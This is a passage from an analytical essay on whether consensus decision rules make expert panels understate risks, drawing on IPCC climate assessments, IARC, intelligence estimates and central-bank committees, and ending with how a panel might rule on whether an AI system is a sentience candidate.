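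Readers sometimes learn about a danger only through cautiously worded findings. The 2013 report judged climate sensitivity "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, "extremely unlikely" to be below 1°C and, with only medium confidence, "very unlikely" to be above 6°C. Leaving out the last judgement would have slightly raised the report's average confidence, but readers would have lost information about the chance of very high sensitivity. The same is true of the 2021 warning about a two-metre rise in sea level, which was labelled "low confidence".

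Readers may still take such language to mean more doubt than intended. In a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in Britain, certain IPCC terms made people think that scientists were "divided" or that predictions were "extreme or implausible" (Gilliver, Euronews, 2025). This communication problem would exist even if every term were exactly right.

### Evidence of a shift towards the severe end

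The strongest evidence against the idea that governments water down the summaries comes from *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (2026), in which Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa compared each Summary for Policymakers with the Technical Summary behind it, in all six assessments from 1990 to 2023. They also compared newspaper coverage in ten American and British outlets with the Summary for Policymakers. They used language models to match and score about 114,000 pairs of claims across the two comparisons.

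The models were used to check whether the later text emphasised the more severe end of the range in the earlier one, dropped terms such as "likely", or favoured the worst emissions scenarios. Both the IPCC's summaries and the newspapers leaned towards the severe end, while staying within the ranges that the IPCC had accepted. The shift came mainly from the choice of numbers within a range, less from dropped qualifiers, and hardly at all from favouring the worst scenarios. Left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers showed similar patterns.

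Roger Pielke explains in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the scale runs from −2 to +2, where zero means no change of emphasis. If the Technical Summary projected a sea-level rise of 0.28 to 1.01 metres, a summary that repeated both figures would score zero. One that emphasised the upper figure would score above zero, and one that emphasised the lower figure would score below it. Galiani and his colleagues averaged the scores and expressed the average as a share of the maximum.

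The shift from the Technical Summary to the Summary for Policymakers was between 4% and 13%, depending on the assessment, or an average of 0.08 to 0.26 points on a scale with a maximum of 2. A 13% shift would result if 26 of every 100 claims moved up one step and the rest stayed where they were. The shift was modest, but it went in the same direction in all six assessments. It was larger in the last three than in the first three, and it peaked in 2007. Newspapers added a further 5% to 9%.

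The researchers ran the scoring with three models, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini gave lower scores than the other two, but all three found a shift in the same direction, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one model. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent human judges would be, because companies train such models on much the same text. All three might read short, plain sentences as more alarming than long technical ones, and even a slight tendency of that kind would matter when the average shift is this small. Pielke calls the findings preliminary, since the paper is a preprint and its data files were not yet available when he wrote.

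Part of the shift may reflect the purpose of a summary. According to Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, a Summary for Policymakers is about a third as long as the Technical Summary. Authors therefore have to leave out most of the material, and they have good reason to keep the findings about the most damaging impacts.

Even if the shift is real, it does not show what governments did, because authors first choose and condense the findings, and governments then negotiate the draft. Authors might have raised the emphasis by 20% and governments reduced that to 13%, or the authors might have been neutral and governments responsible for the whole shift. The measure probably also misses deleted findings, since a claim that is missing from the summary cannot be compared with its original version. Scoring the draft that governments received against the text they approved would separate the two steps,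 and the IPCC publishes both.

The result still counts against the usual complaint. The summaries were not milder than the Technical Summaries, as they should have been if approval regularly reduced them to what the most reluctant government would accept and nothing else offset it.

### Does it refute "least drama"?

Pielke goes further, writing that the study "comprehensively refutes" the claim that climate scientists purposely underplay their findings. He also writes that the IPCC errs "on the side of most drama". He names both Hansen's argument about reticence and the hypothesis of Brysse and colleagues.

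This reading goes further than the data support. Brysse and colleagues attributed the caution to professional norms and did not accuse anyone of understating results on purpose. They were also writing about the science itself, specifically which processes scientists include in a projection and how high they are willing to set the upper limit. Galiani and his colleagues measured a difference in emphasis between two documents and did not test either document against the actual climate. If the chapters understate a risk and the summary then stresses the upper half of their range, the summary can score as severe and still understate the risk.

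Pielke notes that the study covers only two of the seven steps in a chain that starts with the choice of emissions scenarios, and he treats the result as a minimum for the total exaggeration. That would follow only if the other steps also tend to overstate severity. The retired high-emissions scenario supports him on one of them, but the record on sea level suggests understatement, and the temperature projections have mostly been accurate. Nobody has scored the other five steps, which could add to the shift or cancel it.

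The shift was largest in the 2007 assessment, which is also the one critics most often accuse of understatement. Its sea-level range already left out faster ice flow, so a Summary for Policymakers that stressed the top of that range would have scored as severe, even though the authors thought a higher rise was possible.

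## Is the consensus rule the cause, or scientists' own caution?

The clearest understatements in the IPCC's record, on ice sheets and sea level, began in chapters that scientists wrote and governments did not negotiate line by line. This suggests that the caution came from the chapter teams, but it does not explain why they were cautious. The teams worked under a consensus rule, but they also had poor models of ice flow, training that taught them to distrust dramatic claims, and opponents who attacked them in public. Any of these, or several together, could have lowered the estimates.

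The explanations make different predictions, which is the only way to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The consensus rule | A panel publishes weaker statements than its members would make separately | Members are just as cautious when they write alone |
| Norms of restraint | Scientists understate dramatic results even in their own papers | Scientists resist reassuring surprises just as strongly |
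| One-sided attack | Caution grows where critics are most active | Topics that critics ignore show the same caution |
| Anchoring | Published numbers change too slowly in either direction | Numbers move promptly when the evidence does |
| A preference for calculation | Panels omit what they cannot model, whether it is worrying or reassuring | Panels omit only the worrying items |

### Restraint and the fear of crying wolf

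Brysse and colleagues attribute scientists' caution mainly to professional norms. Scientists value objectivity and self-control, and they regard emotion as a threat to good judgement. A conclusion such as the rapid collapse of an ice sheet provokes an emotional response, so they ask for more evidence for it than for a less dramatic one. Their standing also depends on their peers, who are quick to punish exaggeration. Brysse and her co-authors think scientists particularly fear predicting too much. Hansen's earlier suggestion that scientists simply don't like being wrong doesn't explain this, because it would make them equally wary of estimates that are too low.

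Statistical convention has the same slant. A researcher who uses the usual 95% standard will raise a false alarm in about one in twenty cases where no effect exists. If her study is small, she may miss half of the real effects. The established view thus works for a single scientist much as the default outcome works for a panel, because it stands until someone produces enough evidence to change it. This produces understatement only where the established view is the milder one, as it usually is when a danger is new.

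Brysse interviewed ozone scientists, while O'Reilly interviewed specialists on the West Antarctic ice. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, told Brysse that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle", under which people stop listening to a panel that raises the alarm too often. He thought scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than those in the report. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to the IPCC's second and third assessments, thought every report had played down the more extreme possibilities. He thought this was partly because later authors had become more careful after industry groups attacked Ben Santer, a lead author, over the 1995 report.

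These interviews are the most direct evidence that panels publish lower estimates than their members believe. But Shanklin and Harris were giving their impressions of other people's views, and Brysse and colleagues give no figures for the private guesses. A gap between private and published estimates also fits three of the explanations in the table. A member might keep a high estimate quiet because colleagues would block it, because it feels unscientific, or because a newspaper might attack her.

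The 1992 ozone warning is more informative, because no consensus panel was involved. In January of that year a NASA research campaign found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, a sign of coming ozone loss, above the Arctic. On 3 February the agency announced that a major ozone hole could open there in the spring. The chemistry was sound, but the rest of the winter was warmer than expected, so the icy clouds on which the main reactions take place did not form and no hole appeared.

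The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another federal agency implied that the episode was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said there would be no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". Nineteen years later, after an unusually long cold spell, the Arctic did develop an ozone hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

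NASA became more cautious even though it had no reluctant member to satisfy, so caution can grow without a consensus rule. The case fits less well with the theory that restraint is ingrained in scientists. The scientists readily issued a dramatic warning, and the agency became reticent only after the press criticized it.

Brysse and colleagues looked for the effect of scientific norms in a debate without outside pressure. In the 1980s and 1990s, earth scientists argued over whether a giant meteorite had caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs at the end of the Cretaceous period, and no industry had a stake in the answer. Anthony Hallam, an outspoken opponent of the idea, found it "intuitively more satisfying" to look for causes among familiar phenomena. The palaeontologist Dale Russell thought his colleagues preferred whichever hypothesis fitted the data with "minimum astonishment".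 Brysse and her colleagues trace this attitude to the nineteenth century, when geologists came to associate sudden catastrophes with religion and gradual change with proper science.

This debate involved neither a negotiated joint text nor the attacks, so it separates the norm of caution from both. It is still a weak basis for a theory about climate panels, because Brysse and colleagues chose a dramatic idea that won acceptance. Scientists have also resisted many dramatic ideas that deserved it, such as the 1989 claims of cold fusion. In addition, the meteorite fell 66 million years ago and threatens nobody today, so the geologists were resisting a surprising idea rather than an alarming one. A principle of minimum astonishment would make them resist a surprisingly reassuring result too.

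### Why a small tilt could grow in a panel

Several earlier writers had pointed out that consensus procedures hide outlying views and unlikely extremes. Van der Sluijs (2010), for example, considers the neglect of dissent the main weakness of the IPCC's approach. Brysse and colleagues add that the dramatic outcomes are the ones that disappear. They also suspect that the effect is stronger in groups than in individuals, because several scientists who published their own sea-level estimates soon after the IPCC's 2007 report gave figures as high as two metres, far above the panel's range. Those scientists used newer methods, however, so the comparison does not show what they would have written in a group.

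The consensus rule could cause the bias by amplifying a slight caution in individual scientists. Suppose each scientist has a 10% chance of objecting to a sentence that might prove too alarming, and a 2% chance of objecting to one that might prove too mild. An author working alone would let through 90% of the alarming sentences and 98% of the mild ones, a difference that few readers would notice. If all fifteen members of a panel must accept each sentence, and their objections are independent, 21% of the alarming sentences and 74% of the mild ones will pass. Under a majority rule, nearly all of both would pass.

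On this account, the consensus rule amplifies scientists' shared caution. Without a shared tilt, the rule makes statements vaguer but does not push them in one direction, as the example of the five experts and their ranges showed. A shared tilt alone produces a mild bias, and adding the rule can make it strong. The numbers in the calculation are invented, and real objections are not independent, so it shows only that a small effect in people could produce a large one in panels.

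### Attack from one side

Freudenburg, a sociologist, and Muselli trace the tilt to a source outside science. They start from the historian Paul Hirt's study of logging on public land in the United States. Timber companies, often allied with the Forest Service, hired skilled experts to attack any research that suggested cutting less, while optimistic estimates did not face the same scrutiny. The accepted figures for "sustainable" logging ended up more than twice as high as later work could support. This could happen without any dishonesty by the scientists, because a fair-minded reader will trust one side's findings too much if critics test only the other side's.

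Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, argued that the same thing had happened to climate research. Industry-funded critics challenged alarming results and publicised reassuring ones, so the consensus should have settled too low, and later findings should mostly turn out worse than expected. They looked for such findings in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal, which an earlier study had found tended to present climate science as more disputed than it was. They sampled the two hottest and two coldest months of each year from 1998 to 2002, and of 2008.

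| What the article reported about the new finding | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than previously thought | 117 | 85% |
| About as expected | 15 | 11% |
| Better than previously thought | 5 | 4% |

Freudenburg and Muselli urge caution about their own ratio of 23 to 1. They acknowledge that journals prefer findings that change earlier estimates to findings that confirm them. Newspapers also prefer bad news to good. Freudenburg and Muselli treat the four newspapers as a hard test because of the newspapers' bias against the consensus, but they also explain that different reporters, with different habits, write the science stories. If so, a bias in the political coverage is little reason to expect one in the science coverage.

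The temperature record is a further reason for doubt. If 85% of new findings had really shown that the consensus was too mild, the IPCC's projections from those years should have proved much too mild, but its 2001 temperature projection was accurate. Opponents of climate policy have also directed much of their criticism at the temperature record and the claim that people are responsible for the warming, while the understatements occurred in ice and sea level. If attacks alone explained the understatements, they should have occurred in the areas under attack.

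Brysse and colleagues accept that attacks may contribute but doubt that they explain the pattern. The IPCC draws its authors from all over the world, while the attacks were concentrated in the United States, at least until about 2009. They also note that some scientists respond to pressure by defending their positions more firmly. They think outside critics mostly reinforce a reluctance that scientists already have. The newspaper count doesn't contradict this, since new findings would look worse than expected whether critics, norms or the consensus rule had made the earlier consensus too low.

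### A number that stayed put for 28 years

Caution might also mean leaving a published number unchanged. The best-known example is climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. In 1979 a committee led by the American meteorologist Jules Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. According to Skeptical Science, the committee relied largely on the world's first two global climate models, which gave 2°C and 4°C. The IPCC repeated the range in 1990, 1996 and 2001, although by then researchers had far more models and data.

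Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues studied this stability in 1998 and described the range as an "anchoring device". According to Lahn's summary of their account in *Boundary Objects*, modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare models, and assessment reports then used it as shorthand for how much warming to expect. In 1995 the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, made the range one of his main messages to the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention. Scientists and officials could use the same numbers for their own purposes, so long as the numbers did not change.

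According to the IPCC's 2007 report, the 17 models available for the 1996 report gave an average of 3.8°C, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 3.0 to 4.6°C. Simply following the models would have doubled the lower end of the IPCC's range, but the panel stayed anchored at 1.5°C. The range was also loosely defined. The IPCC explained in 2007 that its 2001 report had called the range "likely" only in the everyday sense, without attaching a probability.

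The range finally changed in 2007, to 2–4.5°C with a most likely value of about 3°C, after researchers had found ways to estimate sensitivity from past warming, volcanic eruptions and the last ice age. In 2013 it went back to 1.5–4.5°C because newer estimates based on recent warming were lower. That report gave no best estimate, and Pearce (2013) drew attention to the footnote explaining why, "because of a lack of agreement". The footnote refers to disagreement between lines of evidence, although the quoted phrase sounds like a deadlocked committee. Disagreement between lines of evidence is hard to separate from disagreement between experts when different experts trust different lines. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

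The panel worked by consensus throughout, so the rule cannot explain why the range stayed the same for three reports and then changed three times. New evidence explains the changes better. The rule may still have helped keep the range the same, since it is easy to fall back on a range that everybody has already signed. Either way, the old range did not understate the danger. The models of 1996 ran high, and the middle of the old range, 3°C, is the same as the panel's best estimate in 2021.

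Anchoring may have done more harm at the top of the range. Brysse and colleagues note that a very large modelling experiment published in 2005 implied a chance of nearly 5% that sensitivity exceeds 8°C, and that the 2007 report barely discussed the implications. There was a reason for this, as some of the experiment's high-sensitivity model versions matched present-day observations poorly. But the report also acknowledged that the available methods could not rule out very high values, so a fuller discussion of their implications belonged in it.

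### What scientists can calculate

The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, rejects the idea of a bias against drama. He thinks the cases show that scientists favour quantitative over qualitative reasoning. The IPCC left faster ice flow out of its 2007 range because nobody could calculate it. The 1992 ozone forecast failed because scientists did not make it clear enough that it depended on the weather. On this view, scientists who omit a frightening possibility because they cannot model it would omit a comforting one for the same reason.

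Schmidt also offers counterexamples to the theory of reticence. In the 2010s some researchers predicted the imminent loss of Arctic summer ice by extending a curve, and in 2008 another group forecast a spell of global cooling. Critics, including Schmidt, objected that these predictions lacked a sound physical basis. Schmidt himself helped make a dramatic forecast about Arctic ozone in 2005, and it proved skilful. He adds that the theory is hard to refute, because reticent scientists would not admit to being reticent.

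In a comment below the article, a fellow climate scientist signing himself "stefan" replied that such bold forecasters are exceptions, and that researchers who take this risk face ridicule and lose credibility. He also thought it plausible that writing by consensus favours "the lowest common denominator", which would exclude even reasonable worst cases. Another commenter, Urs Neu, accepted Schmidt's diagnosis but argued that if scientists leave out whatever their models handle badly, the worst cases they discuss can still be misleading.

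The omitted processes, faster ice flow and carbon from thawing permafrost, would both have raised the projections. An even-handed preference for calculation would therefore have produced understatement in both cases, even if scientists had no fear of drama. Neu's point also explains why the temperature projections did well, since temperature is the quantity that models handle best. Of the five explanations, this one fits the uneven record most closely.

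The consensus rule does not explain everything, since the 2007 authors could still have printed their range as a minimum. Scientists choose how much weight to give numbers, and that choice is a kind of caution. In *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* (2024), Târziu, Gusheva and colleagues argue that obstacles in climate research did more to shape the panel's reports than its official mandate, which left it free to decide how to conduct an assessment.

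### Panels that can outvote a member

If the consensus rule is an important cause, bodies that work under other rules should behave differently. The most useful comparison in science is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, which classifies substances and activities by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. Invited experts meet for about eight days on each set of agents. They aim for consensus but may classify by majority if they cannot reach it (IARC, 2019). LSHTM's *Independent, rigorous, vilified*, which defends the agency, explains that industry observers may attend but not vote.

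A panel's decision rule can affect the outcome. In October 2015, a group of 22 scientists from ten countries placed processed meat in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", and red meat one step lower. According to the group's published summary, a majority supported the finding on processed meat. Under a strict consensus rule, the members who disagreed might have kept processed meat in the lower category as well.

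Critics accuse IARC of the opposite fault from the IPCC's. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly advocacy group, alleges "systematic overstatement of carcinogenic hazards" and blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious threat before the proof is complete. A US House committee held a hearing in 2018 on IARC's review of the weedkiller glyphosate, and IARC (2018) denied in a briefing that it had edited the review to reach a particular result. In *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, Infante sees the criticism as an industry campaign.

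IARC's record doesn't establish that majority voting makes panels bolder than consensus does, because three other features of its reviews would lead to more positive findings under any voting rule. IARC answers a different question, whether an agent can cause cancer at all, and will list one even if the risk at ordinary levels of exposure is low. It mostly reviews agents for which some evidence of harm already exists. Its experts have also generally published on the subject.

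Glyphosate offers a partial test of the voting rule's influence, because two panels that could outvote a member reached opposite conclusions about it. IARC classed it as "probably carcinogenic". The European Food Safety Authority, relying on the judgement of most of its experts and noting one minority view, found that studies in rats and mice did not confirm that it causes cancer. The panels counted different studies and weighed them differently, and those differences mattered more than the voting rule.

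### Intelligence agencies and central banks

Critics have also long complained that National Intelligence Estimates, the reports in which US intelligence agencies give their joint view of a foreign threat, reflect the "lowest common denominator". The agencies negotiate the text, and their heads approve it. Critics say the negotiation produces bland wording that no agency objects to. The estimates came to record dissent openly, first in footnotes and later in the main text, where an agency can set out its own view beside the majority's.

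The most notorious estimate, from October 2002, overstated the threat. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement about the nuclear programme, and it was right. If the agencies had needed every member's consent, they could not have made the nuclear claim in that form. A consensus rule would have weakened a false statement, a benefit that critics of such rules seldom mention.

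One estimate can't show what the change in procedure did. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks, relied on some of the same bad sources, and knew that the government was preparing for war. They had also recently failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001, which gave them reason to fear understating danger. Intelligence analysts, unlike climate scientists, tend to face the harshest criticism when they miss a threat. This supports Freudenburg and Muselli's general idea that experts err in the direction that draws less criticism, even though their evidence on climate is weak.

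Interest-rate committees provide better data, because they make the same kind of decision many times a year and each decision is a number. In *Monetary Policy by Committee* (2010), Alessandro Riboni and Francisco Ruge-Murcia compared four models of how such committees decide. In the first, the committee adopts the median member's preferred rate, as under simple majority voting. In the second, the chair controls the agenda, and in the third, the chair dictates the rate. In the fourth, the consensus model, the rate stays where it is unless a supermajority agrees to change it.

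Unlike simple majority voting, the consensus model predicts that decisions will lag behind the median member's wishes, both when rates rise and when they fall. For example, the members of a committee of nine might prefer rates of 3, 3.25, 3.5, 3.5, 3.75, 4, 4, 4.25 and 4.25%. Simple majority voting gives 3.75%, whatever the current rate. If any change needs seven votes and the current rate is 3%, the committee can raise it to 3.5% but no further, because only five members want more than that. If the current rate is 4.5%, the committee can cut it to 4% but no further. If the rate is already between 3.5 and 4%, it stays where it is.

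Riboni and Ruge-Murcia fitted all four models to the decisions of the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Swedish Riksbank and the US Federal Reserve. The consensus model fitted best for all five, even though their formal procedures differ. The Bank of Canada decides by consensus, while the Bank of England and the Riksbank take a majority vote and publish how each member voted. The economists concluded that the committees share unwritten rules that matter more than the written ones.

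A scientific panel may therefore behave as if it had a consensus rule even when its statutes let it outvote members, so changing the written rule might achieve less than reformers hope. The distortion in the model is a delay in moving either way, with no lasting bias to one side. It resembles the long persistence of the 1.5 to 4.5°C range more than the low sea-level estimate.

As in climate science, individual caution could also explain the finding. A central banker who is unsure how the economy will respond has good reason to change rates in small steps, even when deciding alone. A committee of such bankers would also change rates slowly under simple majority voting. The fact that a model fits the decisions best among four candidates therefore doesn't prove that the need for agreement caused them.

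### How far anyone has isolated the rule

The IPCC has always worked by consensus, so researchers can't settle the question by comparing its reports with ones it wrote under another rule. The rule doesn't always lead to understatement, since the panel also followed it when it made accurate temperature projections and when it warned in 2021 about a two-metre rise in sea level. The ozone and dinosaur cases show that scientists can be cautious without the rule. But these cases don't show how much the rule adds when the conditions for caution are already present.

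Comparisons between bodies are hard to interpret because nobody assigns their rules at random. The IPCC's founders wrote their own procedures to suit a politically contested subject, and governments that expect conflict are more likely to insist on a veto. In *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (2018), Andresen, Baral and colleagues reviewed six international environmental regimes, including those on whaling, ozone and climate. They concluded that a scientific committee's design can influence its effect on policy but is "seldom decisive", and that the strength of political conflict matters more. They studied whether governments act on advice, not how strongly it is worded, but the same difficulty applies. A weak statement from a consensus panel may reflect the dispute that led governments to choose consensus.

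Only the jury experiments have changed the decision rule while keeping the task the same. Their participants had no shared reason to fear one kind of error more than the other, so the experiments did not test whether a consensus rule amplifies a shared bias of that kind.

A convincing test would put a real question to real experts. An organiser could ask sixty ice-sheet specialists for private estimates, assign the specialists to panels at random, and have half the panels write by consensus and half by majority vote. If the consensus panels published lower figures than the private estimates and the voting panels did not, the consensus rule would be the cause. If both kinds of panel published lower figures, the cause would be how scientists behave in groups. If the private estimates were too low, which might take decades to discover, the cause would be the scientists' own judgement or their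 models.

None of the research on the IPCC has done this. The expert surveys on sea level come closest, but they used different people from the panel. The size of the rule's own effect on a scientific panel is therefore unknown. The best-supported view is that the missing models account for much of the understatement on ice, that a reluctance to sound alarmist probably added to it, and that the consensus rule made both harder to overcome by giving every doubtful member a veto.

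## Would a consensus rule stop a panel from naming an AI system a sentience candidate?

No official scientific panel appears to have ruled on whether any AI system is a sentience candidate. Researchers could compare a panel's sea level drafts and projections with later measurements. AI sentience has no such record, so this section can only predict the answer from the rules of existing AI panels and what experts now believe.

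### How the existing AI panels decide

A ruling that an AI system is a sentience candidate would most likely come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the United Nations (UN) General Assembly established in August 2025. The panel's members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, according to the UN's *FAQ*. In July 2026 the panel published a preliminary report on AI's capabilities, economic effects, security risks and effects on human rights (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Neither the executive summary nor the table of contents mentions sentience or consciousness. The panel could still take up the subject, because it may write shorter briefs on topics of its choice. One member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, has written about whether robots deserve moral consideration.

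Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI describe their report as a "broad consensus" and do not expect anyone to endorse every point. This is looser than the IPCC's practice, since a member can disagree with a sentence and let it stand, and governments do not approve the text. But the panel has not explained how many objections would stop a sentence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked it to publish that threshold and its method for handling minority views. They also complained that the report smooths over disagreement, although the panel's mandate includes documenting it.

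Other AI panels mix consensus with voting. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that several governments support. Under the *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the chair and secretariat "will work to reach consensus" when members disagree. The European Union has a panel of independent experts to help enforce its AI Act. Under *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), a regulation on how the panel works, a simple majority of members adopts the rules of procedure. Those rules must cover voting, including by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. A panel that can vote may therefore still decide some matters by a consensus rule.

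Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve the panel's reports by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not. It argued that AI raises a broader range of issues than any traditional scientific panel has covered. The UN panel has no such council.

None of these bodies has published a strict unanimity rule. The UN panel is the most likely to face the question and would probably seek consensus first. What it could conclude that way would depend on how much its members disagree.

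### What experts believe about AI consciousness

Two recent surveys asked experts for probabilities. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view on the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain, so the term covers both consciousness and sentience.

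In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and the small field that studies "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked only about systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, and some participants said this restriction lowered their estimates.

| Probability that such a system exists | AI researchers, May 2024 | Invited experts, early 2025 |
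|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey, or by 2025 | Median 1%, mean 12% | Median 4.5%, mean 8% |
| By 2030 | Not asked | Median 20%, mean 26% |
| By 2034 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Not asked |
| By 2100 | Median 70%, mean 61% | Median 65%, mean 63% |

Half of the AI researchers put the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience at 1% or less, but a minority gave much higher estimates, which raised the mean to 12%. The standard deviation was 22 percentage points for these estimates and 34 for estimates about 2100. A panel drawn from this group would include people who thought AI subjective experience very unlikely and people who thought it quite likely.

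Both surveys are imperfect guides to the views of a future panel. AI systems have improved greatly since 2024, and opinions may have moved with them. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Philosophers in a more general 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers were more sceptical about the AI systems of that time, with about 82% rejecting or leaning against the view that they were conscious and 3% accepting or leaning towards it. They were divided on future AI systems, with 39% leaning towards consciousness and 27% against.

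However, a panel would vote on whether a system meets Birch's definition of a sentience candidate, which requires a "realistic possibility" of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, not on whether the system is probably sentient. The definition sets no numerical threshold. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long have argued that a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to give an AI system some claim to moral consideration. The median AI researcher in 2024 already put the chance high enough to meet that standard. But when Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be before granting an AI system at least some moral consideration, the median AI researcher answered 65%.

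Those two thresholds differ by a factor of 650, and most experts' credences about present systems lie somewhere between them. Respondents may have set the bar high because the question omitted cheap precautions, which many people would accept on weaker evidence. Still, two panellists with the same 5% credence could vote opposite ways.

### Agreeing on the evidence

Researchers have tried to make the disagreement more manageable by asking what each theory of consciousness implies about AI. The best-known attempt is *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues, including Bengio and Birch. As a working hypothesis, the paper adopts computational functionalism, the view that a system is conscious if and only if it performs the right kind of computation, whatever it is made of. Many philosophers and neuroscientists dispute this view. Butlin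 and his colleagues adopted it for practical reasons, because if consciousness depended on living tissue, examining an AI system's workings would reveal little about whether it was conscious.

They then derived 14 "indicator properties" that a conscious system should have from several neuroscientific theories, and checked existing AI systems for them. They concluded that no current system appeared to be conscious, but that no obvious technical barriers prevented building one with the indicators. Much of the same group published an updated account of the method in 2025.

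Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The New AI Consciousness Paper* illustrates how a verdict on whether a system is conscious can depend on details of its design. Under recurrent processing theory, a conscious system must feed its high-level representations back into the simpler circuits that produced them. The transformer, the design behind most leading chatbots, only passes information forward, although a chatbot rereads the text it has already produced. Mamba, a rival design from 2023, probably has the required feedback. Two systems that behave alike could therefore get different verdicts.

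A working hypothesis is useful to a consensus panel because members who reject it can still agree on what follows from it. A scientist who believes that only living things can be conscious can accept the sentence "if computational functionalism is true, this system has eight of the fourteen indicators". To call the system a sentience candidate, however, the panel has to judge it without assuming functionalism. Suppose a member gives functionalism a 10% chance of being true, and gives the system a 20% chance of being sentient if functionalism is true. Her overall credence that the system is sentient is at least 2%, and she must still decide whether that is a realistic possibility.

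In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 "stances" on consciousness instead of choosing one. Some stances are formal theories, and others are more general outlooks, such as the idea that consciousness requires a body. Each stance gives weight to particular features, and 206 observable indicators provide evidence about those features. Experts on the systems estimated how likely each system was to have each indicator. The researchers started every system at the same probability of consciousness, one in six, and let the indicators raise or lower it.

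| System | Probability after the evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 28 |
| Chickens | 47% | 4.6 |
| Large language models of 2024 | 8% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.6% | 0.05 |

The likelihood ratio of 0.43 means that the evidence about language models should cut the odds a person gives to the models being conscious by a little more than half. The probability of consciousness ranged from 2% on stances that emphasise biology or physical fields to 57% on one that emphasises complex thinking. The evidence made consciousness more likely on four of the 13 stances. The overall probability stayed at 8% when the researchers weighted the stances by how plausible 13 consciousness experts found them.

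Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because the figure depends heavily on the one-in-six starting point, which they chose for illustration. If the likelihood ratio stays at 0.43, a person who starts at 1% ends at about 0.4%, and a person who starts at 50% ends at about 30%. Two panellists could therefore accept all the evidence and still end up with probabilities that differ by a factor of 70.

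Discussion would help a panel on AI sentience less than it helped the laboratory juries, whose members held different pieces of evidence. The panel's members would mostly have read the same papers, and they would disagree about starting assumptions and which theories to trust.

The model's figures are also out of date because developers have replaced the systems they describe. *The Economist* used updated data for an article in August 2026, but the public results for the 2024 systems rest on only six complete expert surveys and ten partial ones.

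### A panel of fifteen

Suppose a government appoints 15 experts to assess an AI system. After reading the evidence, 12 see a realistic possibility that it is sentient and three do not. The panel considers two statements.

| Rule | "This system is a sentience candidate" | "This system can be ruled out" |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Fails, 12 of 15 | Fails, 3 of 15 |
| Consensus | Fails if any of the three blocks it | Fails if any of the twelve blocks it |
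| 80% supermajority | Passes, 12 of 15 | Fails, 3 of 15 |
| Majority | Passes, 12 of 15 | Fails, 3 of 15 |

Under the unanimity rule the panel can adopt neither statement, so the legal default applies. If the law gives AI systems no protection until a panel names them as candidates, the three doubters get the result they wanted, although four-fifths of the panel disagreed with them. If the law instead required developers to take precautions until a panel ruled a system out, the same split would favour the twelve. An 80% rule lets the panel adopt the first statement, but if one of the twelve changed her mind, support would fall to 73% and the statement would fail.

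The example assumes that most experts already see a realistic possibility. The next table shows how much the rule matters at other levels of support, if the convenor picks 15 members at random and nobody changes their mind.

| Share of experts who see a realistic possibility | Chance that all 15 agree | Chance that at least 12 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 3.5% | 65% |
| 95% | 46% | 99% |

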